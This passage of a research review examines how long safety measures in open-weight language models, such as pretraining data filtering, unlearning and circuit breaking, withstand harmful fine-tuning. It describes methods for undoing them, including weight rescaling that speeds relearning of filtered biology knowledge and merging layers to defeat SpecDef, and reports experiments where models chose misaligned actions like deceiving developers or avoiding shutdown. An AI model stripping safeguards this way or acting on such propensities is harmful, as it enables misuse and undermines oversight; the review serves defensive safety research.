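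The stage at which a defence acts most clearly predicts whether it can be used for open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues point out that fine-tuning-stage and post-tuning defences need someone with central control over fine-tuning. A hosting company has that control, and acting late can be an advantage because the company can repair the model that training produced instead of trying to foresee every dataset and learning rate. *Antibody* notes that alignment-stage methods may lack this flexibility. But when people download a model and train it on their own machines, nobody can make them use a safer training method or repair the result. A developer about to publish weights can therefore rule out fine-tuning-stage and post-tuning defences.

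Developers can use the stage to rule out unusable defences, but the ones left on the list may not work and still need testing. Alignment-stage defences are still present when someone downloads the model, but Hossain and colleagues found that the ones they tested failed. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases and found that a defence from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. Success also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had already had safety training.

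Whether earlier methods generally last longer is a separate question, and it needs evidence from models that people have actually tried to tamper with.

### Where the stages run together

Because "midtraining" has a loose meaning, claims about pretraining can be ambiguous. Suppose a developer announces that it filtered dangerous biology from "pretraining". Unless the developer counts midtraining as part of pretraining, the claim leaves out a stage that often contains a high share of scientific text. The claim would be more useful if it named the datasets that the developer filtered.

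Continued pretraining, in which someone trains an existing model on a large amount of new text, is harder to place. The method is the same as in pretraining, but the original developer may have finished its work months earlier. If a medical company continues pretraining an open-weight model and then adds its own refusal training, it would call the refusal training post-training, while the original developer would consider everything the company did later modification.

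Reinforcement learning doesn't belong to a single stage either. Huang and colleagues describe it as a way to align a model before customers fine-tune it, but also note that customers can use it for fine-tuning, as OpenAI has allowed since December 2024. Li and colleagues use "fine-tuning" broadly enough to include reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even within one company's post-training, the order varies. The K2 Team finished with supervised fine-tuning, so a safeguard added "after reinforcement learning" could still have been followed by more training before release.

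Other changes fall outside the usual sequence. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one, so distillation comes late in the old model's lifecycle and early in the new one's. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that there is still no reliable way to certify that a model's safety training survives distillation, the merging of adapters, compression to lower precision, or fine-tuning on a user's own machine. It recommends rerunning the same safety tests after every fine-tuning or adapter update, whatever the developer calls the stage.

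Regulators need firmer boundaries because legal duties depend on them. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which explain who has obligations under the European Union's AI Act, define a model's lifecycle as beginning when its large pretraining run starts. Any further development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after the model goes on the market. Filtering the data before the run therefore comes before the lifecycle in this legal sense, although the Act still requires providers to document how they clean and filter their data.

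For other companies that modify a model, the Commission looks at how much computing power the modification uses rather than the name of the stage. As a rough test, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. A company that becomes a provider this way has obligations only for its modification.

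This threshold is a workable way to handle continued pretraining, since it makes the new company responsible only if its run is very large. But it doesn't measure how much a modification affects safety. A third of the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining and midtraining would be about 5.7 trillion tokens, while the experiments in *RefusalGuard* badly weakened a small model's refusals with ten examples.

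## The case that earlier interventions last longer

Several research teams expect a safeguard to withstand more tampering if developers apply it earlier in training. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining.
2. Later training adds only a thin layer over that knowledge.
3. A thin layer takes little effort to remove.
4. Knowledge that a model never gained takes much more effort to add.

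If all four are true, a developer about to publish a model's weights should rely more on filtering the pretraining data than on refusal training or unlearning.

Casper and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) go further in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They argue that pretraining gives a model capabilities almost indiscriminately, and that post-training only makes them usable. The other three steps depend on what later training does to the weights, which is harder to observe.

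### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning deletes a skill or only hides it. They worked with small models whose skills they could define exactly. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often the letters *a*, *b* and *c* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared one more time than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

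After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 of the network's units. The model could then count the letter a again, and it got worse at counting b. They call the small addition made by fine-tuning a "wrapper". The original skill is still in the network, and fine-tuning has only changed what the model does with the result. Higher learning rates sometimes disturbed the skill itself, so the finding applies to the usual fine-tuning rates, a tenth of the pretraining rate or less.

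The team also tried small models that write simple stories. They pretrained models on stories with plot twists, then used six fine-tuning set-ups to stop the models from writing twists. A control model never saw a twist in pretraining. Finally, the team trained all the models, including the control, to write twists and checked how many of their stories had one.

| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 updates | 300 updates | 3,000 updates |
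|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them (six models) | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Two of the six models started at 12%, level with the control. They reached 44% and 56% after 30 updates, while the control needed 300 updates to reach 44%. This supports the idea that reviving a suppressed skill takes less training than teaching a new one. But the control had caught up by 3,000 updates, so never having learned the skill only delayed its improvement.

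### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) offers a mathematical reason why the effects of later training might be so easily undone. It treats training as data compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the amount of compression measures how well the model fits a dataset.

They consider three datasets: a large one for pretraining (D₁), a small one for safety training (D₂), and a still smaller one that someone uses for later fine-tuning (D₃). As D₃ grows, the model fits both of the earlier datasets less well, but at very different rates:

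loss of fit on D₂ ≈ k × loss of fit on D₁, where k = size of D₁ ÷ size of D₂

The relation gives only the order of magnitude, and it assumes that D₁ is much larger than D₂, which is much larger than D₃. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training used a billion, k is 1,000, and a small amount of further fine-tuning damages the safety training about 1,000 times as much as the pretraining.

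Dataset size multiplied by loss of fit is about the same for both datasets. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less. They use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour after a little further training.

They looked for two signs of this in real models. The first was resistance, meaning that a model moves towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved snapshots along the way. Training a later snapshot to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

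The second was rebound. The team trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster, before the decline levelled off. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to individual training examples and argues that those most likely to undo alignment are the ones where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the fine-tuning target.

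The formula accounts for the sizes of the datasets but not the order in which the model saw them. On this theory, pretraining has a lasting effect because it uses so much data. Adding a small set of safety documents to the pretraining text would therefore not make their effect last longer than adding them later. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and cost prevented the team from testing elasticity systematically across a whole cycle of pretraining and alignment.

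Some late training also partly withstands later fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model that had reinforcement learning on beneficial traits with the same model before that stage. The researchers fine-tuned both to give bad health advice. Scores on general alignment questions then fell by 0.46 for the model without the extra stage and by 0.07 for the model with it. Both models got worse on health tasks, so the reinforcement learning didn't prevent the damage but limited how far it spread.

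### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether missing knowledge is hard to add to much larger models. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The models had the same design and training settings apart from the filtering, so the team could attribute differences in their knowledge to the filter.

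The target was "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about subjects such as virology and genetics that are harmless in themselves but that someone planning a biological attack might need. The team measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version in which the model sees and rates each answer separately.

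The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms typical of papers on the subject. It checked more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that led the work. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of the terms, so this stage cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents with almost no computation. A small language model trained to recognise the subject then classified the rest. Running both stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the computing power needed for training.

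O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The "strong" version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" version filtered the pretraining documents the same way but used both stages for midtraining, where it removed only 4.96% of documents.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options not shown together | General knowledge (MMLU) |
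|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the filtered models couldn't compare the answer options, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The weak filter barely reduced general knowledge.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers about the subject, from the same collection as the papers the test questions were based on. The attacks ran for up to 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. Some trained all the weights and others used LoRA. The filtered models learned from this, but EleutherAI reports that they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. It calls this tamper "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

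The team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after training. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice test. But after a small amount of fine-tuning on the biology papers, the model's score returned to the baseline. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the team fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the model specialist virology in that time, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in its weights after circuit breaking.

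Filtering wasn't better against every attack. Attacks that disturbed the models' activations worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model weakened these attacks and made it harder for the model to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Later experiments on the same models rescaled the weights before fine-tuning, which the team had not tried.

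O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 updates is not a large amount. Someone who can run 100 updates can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that 10,000 updates are enough to recover the lost performance, although EleutherAI reported a remaining gap.

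Training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless proxy material. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. But nobody knows how good the data must be for the attack to work, so it is hard to guarantee that an attack would cost at least a given amount.

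### Filtering individual tokens

A filter that removes whole documents can discard an entire text about farming because of one sentence on disease. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

They tried two versions of token filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. The largest model trained with removal was so poor at predicting medical text that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth.

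To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on a chosen subject towards a random pattern. For the models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing removal took 13 times as many.

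This gap widened with model size. The fine-tuning needed to undo each safeguard, as a share of pretraining, was smaller in larger models, but it fell faster for unlearning than for filtering. If the trend continues, filtering's advantage over unlearning will keep growing as models get larger, though both will become easier to undo relative to pretraining.

The 1.5-fold advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported over circuit breaking and similar methods. The two teams compared filtering with different post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues also measured recovery by the model's answers to exam questions, whereas Rathi and Radford measured it by how well the model predicted medical papers. A model can probably get better at predicting papers by picking up their style and vocabulary before it learns many facts.

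Maiwald and colleagues found a different trend with scale in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. Larger models needed fine-tuning equal to a larger share of their pretraining to recover performance at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. This may be because all their models had the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Even so, restoring the largest protein model's performance cost at most about $80.

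### Early training and propensities

Filtering limits what a model can do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether pretraining also has a lasting effect on what a model tends to do. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, and a model might learn from them how an AI assistant is likely to behave.

The team trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding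 shutdown.

Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, lowering it to 9%. These documents also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions, which they were not written to match.

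All four models then had the same post-training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, with a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The model with the good examples, which were a relatively small addition to its pretraining data, did so 9% of the time.

The result for the model trained on the bad examples is harder to explain. That model started out worse than the ordinary model, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often, with or without the standing instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, early data can have a lasting effect opposite to its initial one, and a developer can't judge the lasting effect from the base model alone.

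The experiments also give little reason to add the good examples early. In a comparison of when to start adding them, models that saw them throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. Models that saw them only in an extra stage covering the final 1% of training before post-training did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as much synthetic data. Before post-training, adding the examples late had the larger effect.

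The 34% figure may also understate how well ordinary post-training works. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. The team ran each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent with real tools.

Lasting through ordinary post-training is also easier than withstanding an attack. Tice and colleagues found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. The reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, applied much later, did reduce that kind of spread. The two experiments used different models and data, so they don't show that late training is better, but they are some evidence against ranking safeguards by how early they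 act.

### Separating timing from mechanism

Most comparisons between early and late safeguards vary the mechanism as well as the timing. If filtering lasts longer than circuit breaking or RMU, this could be because it acts early, because it leaves the knowledge out, or both.

A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that the mechanism matters a lot. They added false documents about dangerous biology to the midtraining data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to replace than ignorance. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the extra documents often raised the models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models find clues in the questions.

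Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, came closer to testing timing. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text, then used some of those documents to make the model actively worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update in the opposite direction, which raised the model's error on medical text. They compared this with applying RMU to a filtered model after pretraining, using the same number of medical tokens. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one at predicting such papers.

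| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, while applying RMU after pretraining multiplied it by about 1.5. The absolute amounts are still small, since even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to pretrain that model. RMU and the reversed updates also work differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

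Glarou and Jaggi also compared suppression that began at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, and after 60%. They kept the method and the number of reversed updates the same, and adjusted the strength so that the damage to general performance was about equal. Suppression that began later was harder to undo. This may be because a model early in training hasn't yet separated medical knowledge from everything else, so the reversed updates damage features that many subjects share.

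An early start still had an advantage in the larger models. At 521 million weights, suppression from the beginning did less harm to general and biology tasks than suppression from the 60% mark, and it kept about 85% of the resistance. For a developer, deciding when to start therefore partly meant choosing between durability and the model's usefulness on related subjects.

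## Why early timing does not guarantee durability

Acting early isn't enough to make a safeguard last. In experiments, safeguards applied at the same stage withstood quite different amounts of tampering, and moving a safeguard earlier sometimes weakened it. There is also a mathematical argument that even a perfect data filter can't guarantee that a model will be slow to recover the filtered knowledge.

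### Filters with different targets

Data filters all act on the training text, but some have protected models much more durably than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing text about an entire field of science or engineering can build a lasting safeguard into a model. Filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, has not done so, nor has filtering out a niche scientific topic.

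O'Brien and colleagues saw this difference in their own experiments. Their biology filter had resisted 10,000 updates of fine-tuning, so they also attacked two smaller models built by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. Each had 1.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned versions of both models for 1,218 updates on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tried 250 new requests. On average, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered ones. The filtered versions were also much easier to manipulate without any training, using prompts that contained examples of the desired behaviour.

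Circuit breaking worked well in these tests, although in the biology experiments it had failed after a little fine-tuning, while filtering held up. Whether the early or the late safeguard worked better therefore depended on the behaviour the developers wanted to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not carry over to large ones.

Supporters of filtering can reply that it works on knowledge but not on propensities, the explanation O'Brien and colleagues favour. Specialist facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, so a filter has a realistic chance of removing most of them. A model doesn't need them to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Maini's team and another group had suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is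 true of propensities but not of technical knowledge.

Their distinction fits the toxicity results well but is less helpful for niche scientific topics, which are also knowledge. A model may be able to infer much of a narrow topic from related subjects that the filter leaves in. Either way, all of these filters act at the same point in the lifecycle, so a developer who wants to predict how long a filter's protection will last has to know what it targets and how much related text remains.

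### The gpt-oss filter

A filter can also have the right target but remove too little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from its earlier GPT-4o model. The company also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

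The team tested whether this had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general reasoning tests but without the same cuts to its biology data. The team first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide their knowledge. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest, though the team had expected it to do worse. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective.

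Halving a dataset is very different from removing it. If many documents contain the same fact, a model can probably learn it from half of them. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* were far more thorough. OpenAI also compared two separately built models, not a matched pair that differed only in the filter. The result is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering, but it does show that a developer reveals little by announcing that it filtered the pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that if twice as much biology text makes little difference, someone who continues pretraining gpt-oss on more of it may not gain much quickly.

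Safeguards that developers add late also vary in durability. In their earlier paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues tested several post-training defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same biology test as for TAR. At the lowest learning rate, a model protected by an unlearning method called ELM scored above 60% after 120 updates, while one protected by RMU had still not done so after 510. At thirty times that learning rate, all of these defences failed within 20 to 66 updates on average. The difference in durability between these post-training defences therefore depended on the attacker's learning rate.

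### Different starting times within pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same kinds of safety material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. Until the safety material was introduced, each model trained only on safe text. The model that never received it was therefore equivalent to one trained with all harmful content filtered out.

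The team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. The results below are for ordinary decoding, in which the program draws each new token from the ten to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| When the team tested the models | Safest starting time |
|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60%; the model that never got the material was the least safe |
| After instruction tuning, which included some safety training | 20% or 60% |
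| After further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems | About 20% |

Starting time had little effect on general ability. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the earliest start scored highest. Starting at 0% was also best for safety when the team used a decoding method guided by tags on harmful text.

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first. Safety material introduced too early may compete with that learning and leave the model with shallow rules. Later, the model can connect the material to concepts it has already formed, which may make the material harder to remove. Their hypothesis resembles the explanation for Glarou and Jaggi's finding that suppressing medical knowledge worked better later in pretraining.

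An earlier start also meant more safety material, because the model kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount can't fully explain the results, since more material did not consistently make models safer. But safety might rise with the amount only up to a point and then fall, which would also put the safest models in the middle. A cleaner experiment would give each model the same number of safety tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment had that kind of control, but it studied knowledge rather than the propensities that Sam and colleagues studied.

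Defenders of early intervention can answer that even the 60% start is early, because the model still had 240 billion tokens of pretraining and all of its post-training ahead of it. The study therefore leaves open whether pretraining is a better time for a safeguard than post-training. After the maths fine-tuning, the study's closest thing to a durability test, starts at 0% or 20% generally did better than later ones. That gives some support for acting early, but not for the simpler rule that an earlier start is always better. The team didn't test any of the models against harmful fine-tuning.

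### Models that give the same answers but learn at different speeds

The case for filtering depends heavily on the idea that missing knowledge is slow to add. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues asked whether the absence of harmful information at release can guarantee a minimum recovery time. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a developer excludes a randomly drawn set of harmful documents from training, the finished weights contain zero information about that particular set.

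Their argument is easiest to follow with a model that has only two weights, a and b, and computes

output = a × b × x

The input x is either −1 or +1, and the harmful skill is to output x, so the attacker needs the product ab to equal 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², with gradients (ab − 1)b for the weight a and (ab − 1)a for the weight b. Suppose two developers remove the skill in slightly different ways, and the attacker uses a learning rate of 1.

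| Released weights (a, b) | Output | Gradients for a and b | Weights after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Always 0 | −1 and 0 | (1, 1), so the model has recovered the skill |
| (0, 0) | Always 0 | 0 and 0 | (0, 0), so nothing has changed |

Both models output 0 whatever the input, so neither output contains any information about the right answer. Yet one model recovers in a single update, while ordinary gradient descent never moves the other. (An attacker who could edit the weights by hand would only have to change b.)

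Suppose a certificate gives a minimum recovery time based only on the amount of information in the model. Both models contain zero information, so the certificate must give them the same minimum. That minimum can't exceed one update, because the faster model recovers in one. Any attack needs at least one update to recover a missing skill, so the certificate guarantees nothing useful.

Large models have a similar freedom. In the attention layers of a language model, which determine how much each token influences the others, the network multiplies the results of two sets of weights. Multiplying one set by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant doesn't change any output, but it does affect how fast the model learns.

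The two-weight model illustrates how large the effect can be. The weights (1, 1) and (8, ⅛) have the same product, but a small gradient update towards a new target changes that product about 32 times as much from (8, ⅛). The gradient for b is eight times as large there, and each change in b has eight times the effect on the product. The gradient for a is smaller, and a's contribution to the change is negligible.

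An attacker with the weights can try such a rescaling in one pass through the file, without any data or training. A robust certificate therefore has to hold for the fastest version the attacker can reach. Rosati and colleagues note that such a certificate could still be useful if every reachable version of the model were slow. But someone would have to prove that from how the model learns, since the amount of information it contains can't establish it.

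### The order of the training data

Recovery time can also change when the developer removes nothing and only reorders the data. Rosati and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that consists of a single weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0. Training uses one harmful example, whose label is either +1 or −1, and some safe examples labelled 0. Each update moves the weight part of the way towards the current label. If the harmful label is +1, the weight at release is

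w = η(1 − η)^(T − i − 1)

Here η is the training step size, T is the number of training updates, and i is the number of updates before the harmful example. The attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example with step size γ. The loss starts at ½(1 − w)², and each update multiplies it by (1 − γ)². The number of updates needed to reach the threshold ε, rounded up to a whole number, is

recovery time = ln(starting loss ÷ ε) ÷ (−2 ln(1 − γ))

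With three training updates, a training step of 0.5, a fine-tuning step of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.01, the formula gives these results. The last row is for a model whose developer filtered out the harmful example.

| Position of the harmful example | Weight at release | Starting loss | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.125 | 0.383 | 18 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.281 | 16 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.125 | 12 |
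| Left out | 0 | 0.5 | 19 |

In the first three rows, the sign of the weight reveals the harmful label, so the model contains all the information about that label. Recovery still takes 50% longer when the harmful example comes first, because the later safe examples pull the weight back towards 0. Leaving out the harmful example reduces the information to zero but adds only one more update to recovery.

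A language model with 160 million weights behaved in a broadly similar way. The team inserted a block of training on classifying news articles at different points in a longer run on general web text. The model tended to recover the skill faster afterwards when the block came later, with a sharp change near the end of the run. The pattern was weaker for a second task, writing text. If large models behave like this, knowledge from dangerous documents may be easier to recover when the documents appear in midtraining than when they appear early in pretraining. Developers would then have good reason to filter late data at least as carefully as early data.

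A skill the model never learned doesn't always take the longest to add. In another small experiment, researchers trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell world news from business news, and then removed the skill. Relearning it took 252 updates on average. A copy of the original pretrained model that had never been trained on the task needed 75. A model with random weights still hadn't learned it after 1,000.

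The missing skill was quick to add, presumably because general pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model without the task training was also poor at recognising other kinds of news, while the model whose skill had been removed was good at recognising them. But it suggests that how hard a skill is to add depends on what else the model knows, and a filter for one subject leaves most of that other knowledge intact.

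### Rescaling the filtered biology models

Rosati and colleagues then tried rescaling on two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one unfiltered and one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned each on 1,173 hazardous biology questions for 293 updates, about one pass through the pool, and held back another 100 questions for testing. They ran every attack three times, each time with the questions in a different order. The table gives average accuracy after the last update and the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

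| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model was about 10 points behind on the training questions, and rescaling closed that gap. The team could also make the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the biology text and its answers before the attack were unchanged. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers take such rescaling into account.

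The results support a weaker conclusion. Accuracy on the held-out questions is the better sign that a model has learned the subject and not just particular questions. On those questions, rescaling narrowed the filtered model's gap behind the ordinary unfiltered model from almost 15 points to 6. With only 100 held-out questions and three runs, which varied by several points, it is hard to say whether the remaining gap is real.

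A bigger problem is that the team did not rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster. A determined attacker would look for the fastest-learning version of whichever model they had, so a fair test of filtering would compare the fastest version of each. If both had been rescaled, the unfiltered model might again have learned faster. The experiment shows that an attacker can make a filtered model learn as fast as the released unfiltered one, but it does not show that filtering gives no advantage when both models face the best attack.

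The attack was also much shorter than the original study's, which trained the models on scientific papers. Training on multiple-choice questions may teach a model test-taking tricks as well as biology. After fine-tuning without rescaling, the filtered model scored about as well on held-out questions as always choosing the longest answer would on the full test. The exact mathematical effect of rescaling applies to plain gradient descent, which the team used. Other training methods, including the popular Adam, need a separate analysis.

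Some evidence from the same research group favours filtering. In the convergence-rate paper, the filtered biology model needed 126 updates to pass 60% at the highest learning rate, about twice as many as the best post-training defence. At a third of that rate, it had reached only 48% after 510 updates, while the others had all recovered within about 70. However, the filtered model had much less pretraining than the Llama model used for the other defences. Even its unfiltered counterpart scored only 53% on this test, so the filtered model was probably slower partly because it was weaker to begin with.

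The rescaling experiment counts most against the idea that the gap measured in *Deep Ignorance* is a fixed property of missing knowledge, because part of that gap may depend on how the weights were scaled when the attack began. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that their tests gave only a lower bound on the worst case, since other attacks might do better. Rosati and colleagues make a stronger statement about the biology models, but they also write that their theory limits what information removal can certify by itself, not the usefulness of filtering or unlearning.

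### What a certificate would need

A guarantee of slow recovery has to limit how much progress the attacker can make with each update. In its simplest form, if no permitted update can lower the loss by more than δ, then

recovery time ≥ (starting loss − threshold) ÷ δ

An attacker who has to lower the loss from 3.0 to 1.0, and can lower it by at most 0.01 per update, needs at least 200 updates. The per-update limit is hard to prove because it has to hold throughout the attack, as the weights and gradients change, and for every learning rate and rescaling that the guarantee covers, so measuring the model at release isn't enough.

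Researchers have mostly tried to get such limits by shaping the loss surface. Rosati and colleagues' convergence-rate paper proposed SpecDef, which greatly enlarges certain values inside a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay almost the same. This makes the loss surface so steeply curved that fine-tuning either must take steps too small to work or breaks the model. At high enough settings, one or the other happened at every learning rate they tested.

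SpecDef is also evidence against ranking safeguards by how early they act. A developer applies it once, after all training and just before release. This took less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights. When attackers didn't adapt to it, SpecDef held up better than every other defence in the comparison, including the filter that acted throughout pretraining.

But the same paper proves that an attacker who understands this kind of protection can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the extra size grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. With SpecDef itself, the attacker could simply merge the extra layers back into the original ones. The method also slows training on any data, so it would stop both hospitals and criminals from adapting the model.

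*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proposes BECON, a defence that combines steep curvature with a plateau around the released weights, where harmful gradients are small and the attacker's first steps achieve little. In tests, BECON increased resistance to harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving the model's usefulness and its ability to learn harmless tasks. However, Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening the loss surface alone is unlikely to work, because an attacker can take larger steps where the surface is flat.

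Rosati and colleagues think that defending against attackers who can choose their own method will require more than slowing down training. They see slower training mainly as a way to prevent accidental misuse. Another 2026 paper from their group studies guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about the attack.

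## Classifying by mechanism

A safeguard's mechanism is what it changes in or around the model. Data filtering and circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared, differ in mechanism as well as timing. Safety engineers have ranked protections by mechanism for decades, and some AI researchers now do something similar.

### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

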